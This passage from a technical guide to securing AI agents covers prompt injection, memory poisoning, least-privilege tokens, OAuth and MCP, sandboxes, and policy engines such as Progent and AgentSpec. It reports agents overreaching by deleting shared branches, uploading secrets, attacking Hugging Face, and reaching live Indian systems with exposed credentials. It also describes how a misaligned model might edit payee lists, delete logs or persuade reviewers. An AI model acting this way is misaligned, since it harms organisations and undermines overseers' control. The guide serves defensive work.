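An agent can also lose track of where a text came from once the text is in its memory. Roesner found that some browser agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were rewriting and compressing their memories. An agent that would reject a website's instruction on first reading may later find the same instruction in its own memory, with no sign of its origin.

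In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that researchers have demonstrated most of these attacks so far and that criminals do not yet use them widely. However, criminal use would be hard to count because the harm may appear weeks after the attacker's message. The defences have also had little testing, and none of the benchmarks in Chu's survey covered attacks that work across sessions.

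The runtime can stop this threat when the agent tries to write to memory, by refusing to store facts from untrusted sources or by recording the source with each fact. A check on the later payment can also block the loss, but it leaves the false note in memory, so the agent may try the payment again next month.

### People who misuse a shared agent

Some agents serve many users and have more authority than any one of them. A malicious user can give such an agent instructions through the channel it is supposed to obey, so separating instructions from data does not protect against this threat.

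In 2026 attackers used Meta's support tool for Instagram to take over other people's accounts. The tool, High Touch Support, helped people who had lost access to an account and could email them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account. Attackers gave their own addresses and received the links. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) puts the total at 20,225 accounts. Meta dated the start of the incident to 17 April and discovered the flaw on 31 May.

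The totals may be somewhat high, since Meta calls its count of 37 Nebraska users an upper bound because some of the accounts' real owners may have made the requests. Meta also maintains that the AI tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". If so, the attackers did not need to defeat the model's safeguards, because the ordinary code lacked a check comparing two email addresses. Meta has promised to add that check before relaunching the tool. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, kept the attackers out of accounts that had it turned on.

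An attacker can also impersonate the user. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could start some of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks by faking a mouse click (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude for Chrome did not check that a person had clicked, so another extension could make it read the user's email, documents and calendar.

In both cases, the gateway or runtime should establish who is making a request before the model receives it, and the application should apply that person's permissions instead of the agent's broader ones.

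### Overreach and honest mistakes

An agent can cause the same damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, distinguishes two causes. In overreach, the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In an honest mistake, it gets a fact wrong, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, lines of work stored on a shared code server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token, a secret that gives access to the engineer's code, to an internal computing cluster. A third agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, although the first could equally be considered an honest mistake.

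The distinction still helps when choosing a remedy. An agent that can look up who owns a database is less likely to damage someone else's by mistake. Preventing overreach requires limiting the agent's authority, because the agent may already know whose database it is. Another of Anthropic's examples could be a mistake or overreach. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague.

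Input filters screen for text planted by an attacker, so they cannot stop an agent's own mistakes. A verifier can compare the agent's plan or tool call with the user's words, and the application can deny the agent permission to delete shared work. Backups make some of the damage reversible.

Agents have also acted against organisations that had no part in their task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in a British government cyber test taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

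More cases became public in October 2026, when India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, announced that several AI developers had disclosed incidents in which their models exceeded their assigned tasks and reached live Indian systems. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that the agents used credentials and connection settings left exposed in places such as public code repositories. None of the affected organisations had noticed the activity, which the developers found in internal reviews.

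The people who set up such tests bear some of the responsibility. The testing company Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it gave a fictional company in one hacking exercise a name that matched a real domain. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and still reach a stranger's system. A network rule that allows connections only to the test machines would block that access even when the instructions contain such an error.

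These cases show that an agent may use any credential it can reach, including ones nobody meant it to use. They mostly involve research and testing, often with open internet access and hacking tasks, so they are not evidence of how often an office agent would overreach.

### A model with goals of its own

A *misaligned* model pursues an aim that neither its user nor its developer gave it. Anthropic lists this as a separate threat and says it does not currently see it in practice, but that statement predates the attack on Hugging Face, which is hard to classify. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in that attack had coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised.

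Anthropic's answer to all its threat classes is to block the dangerous action, whatever caused it. Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. These positions are compatible, because a payment check that cannot detect poisoned memory or a hidden goal can still block the resulting payment.

A misaligned model differs from other threats in that it may work against the controls themselves. It could edit a list of approved payees, delete a log entry, or write a persuasive explanation for the person or model that reviews its actions. The controls most likely to hold are those it cannot alter or get around by persuasion, such as permissions enforced by the bank.

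### Two quick tests

Tracing every path takes time, but two rules of thumb can identify the riskiest designs early. In 2025, Simon Willison named the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Text planted in the untrusted content can make an agent with all three leak private data, and removing any one prevents that attack. The invoice agent has all three, because it can open bank statements, read strangers' emails, and write to any address. A way to send data out is easy to overlook, since even loading a web page sends information to the site's owner.

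The trifecta concerns data theft. It does not cover a prompt injection that makes the agent pay the wrong supplier or delete a file, because such an attack can succeed without leaking private data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, covers more. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
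- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions or another reliable check should validate them. The invoice agent falls under this rule because of its payments as well as its emails, and the firm could comply by having the bookkeeper confirm each payment and email.

The Rule of Two also has gaps. An agent that reads only its user's instructions and the team's own code has two of the properties, so it passes, but it could still delete the team's remote branches. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post in public also passes if it has no private data, although planted text could make it publish something damaging. The limit applies to a single session, while poisoned memory carries untrusted text into the next one. The exception for supervised agents depends on the supervision working. Meta's own support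 tool took requests from strangers, had access to private accounts and could trigger password resets, and the check meant to validate those requests had a bug.

### The invoice agent's threat table

The table applies each threat to the bookkeeper's task. The last column is for a design in which ordinary code enforces the firm's existing rules on payees, amounts and file access.

| Threat | What could happen | Where to stop it | Do the current rules stop it? |
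|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, payment | The outsider's email makes the agent pay $1,900 to an unfamiliar account | Tool call: compare the account number with the approved list | Yes |
| Prompt injection, data | The same email makes the agent send a bank statement to an outside address | Tool call: restrict recipients | No |
| Altered tool | An update to read_file copies the firm's documents to another server | Before installation, and in a sandbox around the tool | No |
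| Poisoned memory | The agent saves a false account number for Acme and uses it next month | The write to memory, and the later payment | The payment only; the false note remains |
| Malicious user | A colleague with no right to make payments gets the agent to pay Birch Freight $2,000 | Before the model runs, and at the bank: check who is asking | No |
| Overreach | The agent pays Acme, then settles old bills from the other two suppliers | Planning or tool call: compare with the request for one payment | Only above $2,000 per payment or $5,000 a day |
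| Honest mistake | The agent pays last month's Acme invoice again | Tool call: check the invoice number against past payments | No |
| Model with its own goals | The agent tries to add a payee to the approved list | File permissions: keep the list where the agent cannot write | Yes, if read_file is its only route to the list |

The firm's rules mostly cover payments, and they stop the outsider's attempted fraud. They don't protect the bank statement, which no one can recall once it has been sent. Restricting recipients would barely limit the agent here because this task needs only one address. The duplicate payment and the colleague's request are harder to prevent because both are payments of a permitted size to an approved supplier. A check would also need information about what the firm has already paid and who is asking.

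## Limiting the agent's accounts, tools and network access

The firm can close several of the gaps listed in the invoice agent's threat table before the agent reads any mail, by limiting its accounts, tools and network connections. Text the agent reads later cannot change these limits unless the agent can edit them.

### Whose account the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it work in the user's session. A browser agent does this whenever it acts on a website where the user is logged in. The website receives the same login cookies from the agent as from the user, so the agent gets all of the user's permissions there. For example, an agent in a bookkeeper's session can add payees on the bank's website if the bookkeeper can. Users may have no way to narrow this access. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they could not set any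 permission policy for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

Instead of sharing the bookkeeper's password with the agent, the firm can give the agent its own identity and a *token*, a string that a service accepts in place of a password. The firm can then give the agent fewer permissions than the bookkeeper has, cancel them without changing the bookkeeper's password, and see in the bank's log which payments the agent made. If the token expires after an hour, a thief has little time to use it. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) summarises work by South and colleagues that extends existing login standards so that each credential belongs to a particular agent and has precise limits that an auditor can check.

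Even when an agent has its own identity, a system should check who is asking it to act. A bank, for example, should allow a payment only when both the agent and the person who requested it are authorized to make it.

Some agents delegate parts of their work to sub-agents, which need their own permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose host program sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. When the agent delegates a subtask, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and the host removes any that the agent may not pass on. Text planted in the code cannot raise the limit because the host has already set it.

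### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a user's account without learning the password. Each token carries one or more *scopes*, which are named groups of operations such as reading mail or sending it. The service's developers define the scopes, and the user approves them on a consent page.

MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth for servers that agents reach over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, which were published on 28 July 2026. Suppose the firm's mail service runs an MCP server. The runtime contains a client that obtains access in five steps:

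1. The client sends a request without a token. The mail server refuses it and replies with the scopes that the request needs and the location of its authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens.
2. The client opens the bookkeeper's browser at the authorization server. Its request lists the scopes and identifies the mail server as the place where it will use the token.
3. The bookkeeper logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
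4. The client exchanges the code, together with a secret value that it created earlier, for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The mail server checks that the token is valid, was meant for this server and covers the operation.

An MCP server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not forward the tokens it receives, so a malicious tool server that receives the agent's token cannot use it to read the firm's mail. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the July revision also requires clients to check which authorization server a response came from, when the response includes that information. Tabata notes that these are established OAuth practices.

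A reviewer still has to check each connection, because authorization is optional in MCP. Under its rules, local servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Those credentials may have no scopes.

Even a correctly issued token can be too broad for the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes limit the type of operation but not the details implied by the user's task. A scope for sending mail allows an agent to email a receipt to the accounts mailbox, but also to email a bank statement to a stranger. Developers can make this worse by treating access to a tool as permission for every use of it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes this as a common default in agent frameworks.

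### Permissions that outlive the task

An agent may need another scope halfway through a task. Under the MCP rules, the server refuses the request and lists the scopes required. The client should then ask for a new token that covers those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This keeps earlier parts of the task working, but the agent's permissions grow with each new scope and nothing in the procedure reduces them.

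The client may also hold a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. So even if each access token lasts only an hour, the agent can keep its access for longer. Tabata considers refresh tokens useful for agents that keep working long after the user's last message, but nobody may be monitoring the agent by then.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent ask once for all the scopes a workflow needs. The user would see fewer consent pages, but an invoice agent would already have permission to pay while it was reading mail from strangers.

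*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. The bank may be right to accept the agent's payment to Acme today, but the agent shouldn't still be able to make payments next week, so the firm should revoke both kinds of token when the task ends.

### MiniScope's search for the smallest set

Someone has to decide which scopes a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends applying least privilege to the tools the agent can see, each call and its arguments, the data that comes back, and the permissions of sub-agents. Scopes mainly help limit which calls the agent can make.

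*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent's plan to calculate which permission scopes the agent needs. It starts with a service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that permit each call. It places one scope below another if the broader scope permits everything the narrower one does. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers every call in it, and asks the user to approve any the agent does not yet have.

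The calculation is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each scope *v* has a variable *x*(*v*), which is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 otherwise. The cost of a scope is the number of calls it permits. MiniScope minimises the total

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*)

under the condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one selected scope permits that call.

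Suppose the bookkeeper's mail service offers these scopes:

| Scope | Calls it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| mail.search | Search; list folders | 2 |
| mail.attachments | Open an attachment; list attachments | 2 |
| mail.read | Search; open an attachment; export the whole mailbox | 3 |
| mail.send | Send | 1 |
| mail.full | All six calls above, and delete | 7 |

The invoice task needs three calls: search, open an attachment, and send. Each gives one condition:

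- Search: *x*(search) + *x*(read) + *x*(full) ≥ 1
- Open an attachment: *x*(attachments) + *x*(read) + *x*(full) ≥ 1
- Send: *x*(send) + *x*(full) ≥ 1

Selecting mail.full satisfies all three conditions at a cost of 7. Without it, the third condition requires mail.send, which adds 1. The other two conditions then require either mail.read, which brings the total to 4, or both mail.search and mail.attachments, which bring it to 5. MiniScope would therefore choose mail.read and mail.send. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would have selected mail.search, mail.attachments and mail.send instead.

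Counting calls is a weak measure here because the set with fewer calls lets the agent export the whole mailbox, while the other adds only the ability to list folders and attachments. Zhu and colleagues allow developers to weight calls differently. If the firm gives exporting the mailbox a weight of 5 and every other call a weight of 1, mail.read has a total weight of 7, and the set with mail.search and mail.attachments then has the lowest total.

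### MiniScope's results

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, not counting the time users would take to answer. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models picked the best set under MiniScope's own cost rule in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. Because that rule defines "best", these figures do not show that MiniScope's choices are always the safest.

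Zhu and colleagues also used the calculation to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six with more permissions than their listed actions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 calls when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete mail, although its interface offered only reading. The problem extends beyond agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* reports a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web had unnecessary scopes.

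MiniScope cannot stop an agent from misusing a scope that the user has approved, for example by sending a permitted message to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues accept this because asking about every recipient would tire users. Permissions expire at the end of the session by default, but a user can make them permanent by selecting "Always allow".

### When no set is the smallest

Neither permission set in the mail example is strictly smaller, because each permits something the other does not. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office and directory services, had no single smallest set of permissions. For tasks built from Google's own groups of related calls, the share was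 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages do not measure how often a working agent would face such a choice.

In one of Xu's examples, either of two scopes is enough for a request to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One scope permits 286 calls across 10 services, and some of those calls change data. The other is Google's read-only option, but it permits 565 calls across 27 services. A firm that mainly fears damage should prefer the read-only scope, while one that mainly fears leaks may prefer the scope that reaches fewer services.

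Xu also gave six leading models a choice between sets of permissions. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a set with no strictly smaller alternative. But in 22.1% of decisions, another set was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: the number of calls, the number of calls that change data, the services reached and the administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

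### Sandboxes for files and network connections

Scopes limit what the agent can do through a service, but an agent that can run commands may also reach files and websites directly. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits everything running inside it. The limits are enforced by the operating system or by a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. A file-system sandbox gives access only to selected folders, often read-only. A network sandbox blocks outgoing connections except to approved addresses. An agent usually needs both, since it could otherwise upload the files it can read or take secrets from elsewhere on the machine.

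Pirch and colleagues describe "wrapper" agents, which run an existing agent inside an isolated environment instead of rebuilding it. Their attacks on session data and messaging also worked on NemoClaw, which is a wrapper. Isolating the whole agent protects the host machine, but it does not separate the agent from the data and accounts it uses for its work.

Agents like OpenClaw need keys for the model and passwords or tokens for the user's accounts. If these credentials are stored inside the sandbox, in a file or environment setting that the agent can read, a planted instruction can make the agent copy them. MiniScope avoids this by keeping the real credentials in a separate component, which checks each call and attaches the credential only if the user has granted permission. The agent receives a session token that works only through that component. This prevents it from copying the real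 credentials, though it can still misuse a permitted call.

An agent can also leak data through an approved website. A coding agent may need a code-hosting site to download software, but the same site lets users post public comments, and the agent could put a password in one. Blocking all other addresses would not prevent this. The proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic, would also have to block posting. Even then, the agent could send data out in a page request.

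### A separate environment for each application

When an agent runs all its applications in a single sandbox, text from one can influence how the agent uses the others. *IsolateGPT* (2024) puts mutually untrusted applications in separate environments. According to Zhu and colleagues, a trusted central hub plans the work and handles all communication between them. Michael and Roesner add that the system asks the user for permission and uses ordinary code to apply the user's decisions to later requests.

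With this design, an altered file tool could not call the payment tool directly or read its memory. But the invoice task requires the hub to pass an amount from the mailbox to the bank. Isolation limits the routes between applications but does not ensure that this amount is correct.

### ceLLMate: a sandbox for browser agents

A browser agent is harder to limit because its basic actions are clicks and keystrokes, and the same click may open an email or delete one. Blocking individual actions also leaves the agent other ways to get the same result. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from going directly to a website, but it still reached the site through a search engine.

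One sandbox for browser agents checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because any click that changes something on a site eventually produces one. Each website publishes a list, called an *agent sitemap*, that matches requests to actions such as "PlaceOrder", along with policies that allow, deny or set conditions on those actions. Before the task starts, a language model uses the user's request to select the policies the task needs. The model receives no web page content at this stage, so text planted in a page cannot influence the selection. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then enforces it until the task ends.

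Meng and colleagues tested the sandbox on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue (a public report of a problem) and to vote for one. In place of the agent, they ran 12 scripts that carried out attacks, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, so the result did not depend on whether a model resisted injection. The sandbox blocked all 12, each of which needed an action that the policy did not permit. The test therefore confirms that the enforcement works, but it does not cover attacks that use permitted actions. For example, an attacker could still make the agent reveal a secret in a comment.

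A series of page loads took 13.93 seconds without the sandbox, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with the sandbox and 100 sitemap entries, and 16.02 seconds (15.0% longer) with 300 entries. The sandbox used about 25 MB of memory. Three language models selected the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks that also required a value such as a spending limit, they got both the policies and the values right in 81–97% of cases.

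Its main practical drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations, and an incomplete sitemap gives incomplete protection. They also require that a site's policies can be ranked by the actions they allow, so that the least permissive choice is clear. Xu's results suggest that this may not be enough, because two policies can each allow something that the other doesn't.

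### Settings for the invoice agent

The firm can now set narrower limits for the bookkeeper's task:

| Part | Setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate agent account, with tokens that the firm revokes after the task | Misuse while the task is running |
| read_mail | Permission to search and open attachments | The planted email still reaches the model |
| read_file | Not available, because this task does not need it | The agent may find sensitive files in the mailbox instead |
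| send_mail | The mail server delivers the agent's messages only to the accounts mailbox | The agent attaches the wrong file |
| send_payment | A bank token for approved payees, with the existing limits on amounts | The agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong supplier |
| Network | Connections only to the model provider, the mail server and the bank | Data can leave through any of these services |

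These settings block both of the outsider's original instructions. The bank refuses the unfamiliar account, and the mail server refuses the outside address. Removing read_file also prevents the agent from reading the bank statement if the only copy is in the shared folder.

The bank token does not prevent the agent from paying the wrong amount. If the agent misreads $1,240 as $1,420, or an attacker changes the figure on Acme's invoice to $1,990, the token still allows the payment because Acme is an approved payee and the amount is below $2,000. The firm could issue a token for exactly $1,240, but the correct amount is in an attachment that the agent has not opened when the task starts. The bookkeeper would have to read the invoice first, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to do.

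*Beyond OAuth* argues that narrower scopes are not enough, because a scope cannot require a value in one service to match a value in another, such as a payment and the invoice it settles. It proposes PAuth, a system that derives the permitted operations from the user's request. In a benchmark that included AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. Checking the payment against the invoice would catch an agent's misreading of the amount, but it would not catch an attacker's change to the invoice, because the two amounts would still match.

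## Writing rules for individual actions

A bank token restricted to approved payees has the same limits for every task. The runtime can apply finer rules to each tool call, based on who made the request and what the agent has already done.

### A policy as a function

Written as a function, a policy π takes five inputs and returns one of three answers:

π(*p*, *a*, *x*, *h*, *c*) ∈ {allow, deny, ask}

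- *p* is the principal on whose authority the agent acts.
- *a* is the action, such as send_payment.
- *x* is the list of arguments, such as the payee and the amount.
- *h* is the history of earlier calls.
- *c* is the context, such as the date, the user's task or the source of an argument.

Many rules use only some of these inputs. Suppose the firm opens a second account, in euros, and lets the agent pay small bills from it. The agent may pay only approved payees, at most €500 per payment and €1,000 per day. Checking the payee and the €500 limit requires only the action and its arguments, while checking the daily limit also requires the history.

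### Enforcement, step by step

When the model proposes a payment, the runtime applies the policy before the bank receives anything:

1. *Parse.* The runtime turns the model's output into a tool name and arguments, and refuses the call if an argument is missing or malformed.
2. *Add facts.* It looks up anything the model should not supply itself, such as the user's identity and the total already paid today.
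3. *Match.* It finds the rules for this tool and tests their conditions.
4. *Decide.* A matching rule that forbids the call takes priority over one that allows it. If no rule matches, the runtime refuses the call. This is default denial.
5. *Act.* If the answer is "allow", the runtime runs the tool with exactly the arguments it checked. If the answer is "ask", it holds the call until a person decides. If the answer is "deny", it puts an error message where the tool's result would have gone.

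*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works roughly this way. By default, its error message gives the reason for the refusal, suggests other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's task. In the paper's example, a planted email makes the agent try to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks the message, and the agent then posts the summary the user wanted. A rule can also end the run or refer the decision to the user.

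The default message encourages the agent to look for another way to do what it has just failed to do, which is safe only if rules also cover the alternatives. Progent can run inside the agent's software or as a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy is easier to install, but it misses tools built into the agent that bypass it.

### Progent's rules

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match a text pattern or combine other conditions. In simplified notation, part of the firm's rule would be:

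```
allow send_payment
  when payee in [Acme, Birch Freight, Corner Properties]
  and amount <= 500
```

This blocks a €600 payment to Acme and any payment to a stranger.

A firm will usually want some rules that apply to every task and others that apply only to the current one. Progent checks the permanent rules first, and checks the task's rules only if no permanent rule matches. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay only Acme but the rule above is permanent, that rule still allows a payment to Birch Freight, and Progent never checks the narrower rule. The firm should write its permanent limits as prohibitions, such as a ban on payments above €500, and leave permissions to the task's rules.

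A language model writes the task's rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. Some requests don't contain enough information for this. If the user asks the agent to "do what Alice's email asks", the model can't tell which tools are necessary until the agent has opened the email. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules after a tool call. The model first decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether the rules need updating, and reads the result only if they do.

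Because an attacker may have written that result, ordinary code checks each proposal. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the new policy only lowers the limit from €500 to €200, no such call exists. If it adds a payee, Delta, the solver finds one, such as a €100 payment to Delta, and the new policy needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

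*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool's result could lead Progent's updates to loosen the rules. The solver's check blocks such changes unless the user approves them, so it gives no protection if the user accepts every request.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. They automatically approved every proposed expansion to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

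The initial rules provided most of the protection. Without any updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. The rate was 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, but the test assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a user would see few approval requests on tasks like these.

Shi and colleagues also planted instructions for the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. This raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

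The Progent evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop such attacks, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel. It also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's reply, or agents that work by clicking on a screen.

### AgentSpec: rules that respond to events

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, start from an event instead of a list of permitted calls. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. A rule for the euro account might be:

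```
rule @unknown_payee
trigger send_payment
check !is_approved_payee
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the runtime prompts the user whenever the payee is not on the list. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The last option is weaker, since text still in the model's context may have led it to propose the payment.

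Unlike Progent, AgentSpec lets a call proceed if no rule applies. A developer can therefore add it to an existing agent without listing everything the agent is allowed to do, but gives up fail-safe defaults. The rule also relies on the function is_approved_payee, which somebody has to write, and a mistake in that function will not be visible in the rule.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on dangerous requests, not on prompt injection:

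| Agent | Test | Result with handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 25 kinds of risky code, 30 cases each | Stopped over 90% of unsafe executions |
| Household robot | Ten kinds of hazard | Carried out no hazardous tasks; completed safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Self-driving car | Eight situations that had led to traffic violations | Complied with the law in every run |

The developers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's descriptions of each risk. The results therefore show that the language can express such rules, but they give less evidence about risks the developers had not read about beforehand.

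The checks took little time. Reading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and testing its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot. The coding agent needed 25.4 seconds per run and the robot needed 9.82. Asking a person or a model takes longer.

### Rules that remember

A rule that looks at one call at a time cannot enforce the daily limit. Suppose the agent makes three payments of €400 on the same day:

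| Payment | Paid earlier that day | Rule without memory | Rule with a daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 to Acme | €0 | Allow | Allow |
| €400 to Birch Freight | €400 | Allow | Allow |
| €400 to Corner Properties | €800 | Allow | Deny, because the total would be €1,200 |

The runtime needs to store the day's total, *T*. It allows a payment of amount *x* to an approved payee if

*x* ≤ 500 and *T* + *x* ≤ 1,000

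and then adds *x* to *T*.

The runtime must keep the total per bank account, because a per-session total would restart from zero with each new session. It must also check and update the total in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, if *T* is €400 and two requests for €400 each arrive together, the runtime could calculate a new total of €800 for each request and allow both, bringing the real total to €1,200.

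Progent's conditions cover only the current call's arguments, so they can't enforce a daily payment limit on their own. Its model could propose a lower limit after each payment, and the solver would accept the change because it narrows the permissions, but the daily limit would then hold only if the model did this every time.

Earlier calls to one tool can also affect whether a call to another is safe. A message to an outside address may be harmless until the agent has opened a bank statement. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies attribute-based access control to such sequences. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, the target address, and earlier calls in the session. The firm could forbid send_mail to outside addresses once read_file has opened a statement.

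Developers add a small client to each agent with about ten lines of code, and the client sends the details of each call to a central server. The server applies the rules and can refer difficult cases to a language model or a person. One server can manage agents on several machines, so staff can change a rule in one place. The paper describes the design and the public software but has no measurements of attack success, utility or delay.

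### Agenra's quotas

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for permissions that an agent can use up. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The application also specifies which directory lookup supplies Alice's address, so the permission does not cover an address from a planted message.

Agenra keeps two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application, and a call needs a permission from both. If the user allows two messages and the application allows one, the second message fails. Agenra subtracts each use from the number allowed before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. This is inconvenient when a message was never sent, but safer for payments, because the bank may have already paid even if a lost connection makes the call appear to fail.

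Its quotas limit the number of uses, not the amount of money, and do not reset each day. The firm could allow two payments of up to €500 per task, which would keep each task's total within €1,000. But the agent could not then pay three bills of €300, which total only €900.

Permissions that run out also make rules harder to change, because widening one can block a legitimate task. Suppose a policy allows one payment to Birch Freight and, next on the list, one to Acme. The firm then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so a payment to Acme now uses up the widened one. The agent can no longer pay Birch Freight, but it can pay Acme a second time under the remaining permission.

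Agenra checks whether a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. In a test of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A revision that passes this check may still be unsafe, because it can also permit new sequences, as when it raises a limit from one message to two. The core that makes these decisions runs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code, but the Python code that connects it to the tools has no such proofs.

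For tasks of three to five calls, the median running time was 1.27–3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.76–1.52 milliseconds with a plain Python version. Setting up each task in Lean took another 22 milliseconds.

The trials with real models were small. Planted text made an unguarded Qwen model send the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model in one of 20. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, but so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand. Under attack, Qwen completed only five of 20 tasks and Hermes ten, with or without a guard, so blocking the wrong message did not lead the agents to send the right one. In further tests with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those tests provide no evidence of a benefit.

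### A harmful payment that satisfies every rule

Suppose Birch Freight, an approved supplier, emails a €480 invoice for a delivery it never made. If the agent has paid nothing else that day, every rule for the euro account allows the payment, because the payee is on the list, the account number is correct, the amount is below €500, and the daily total is within the limit.

The rules still limit the loss. Birch Freight could collect two such payments a day, or €960, before the daily limit blocked a third payment. If nobody noticed, it could collect €19,200 over 20 working days.

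The firm could add a rule that every freight payment needs a matching delivery record. This would stop the false invoice, as long as neither the agent nor the supplier can write to those records. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the firm has to keep the records in a form that code can check.

### Who writes the rules

Handwritten rules are the easiest to review, because the person who wrote them can explain what they are for. They also take the most work, particularly when the permissions depend on the task.

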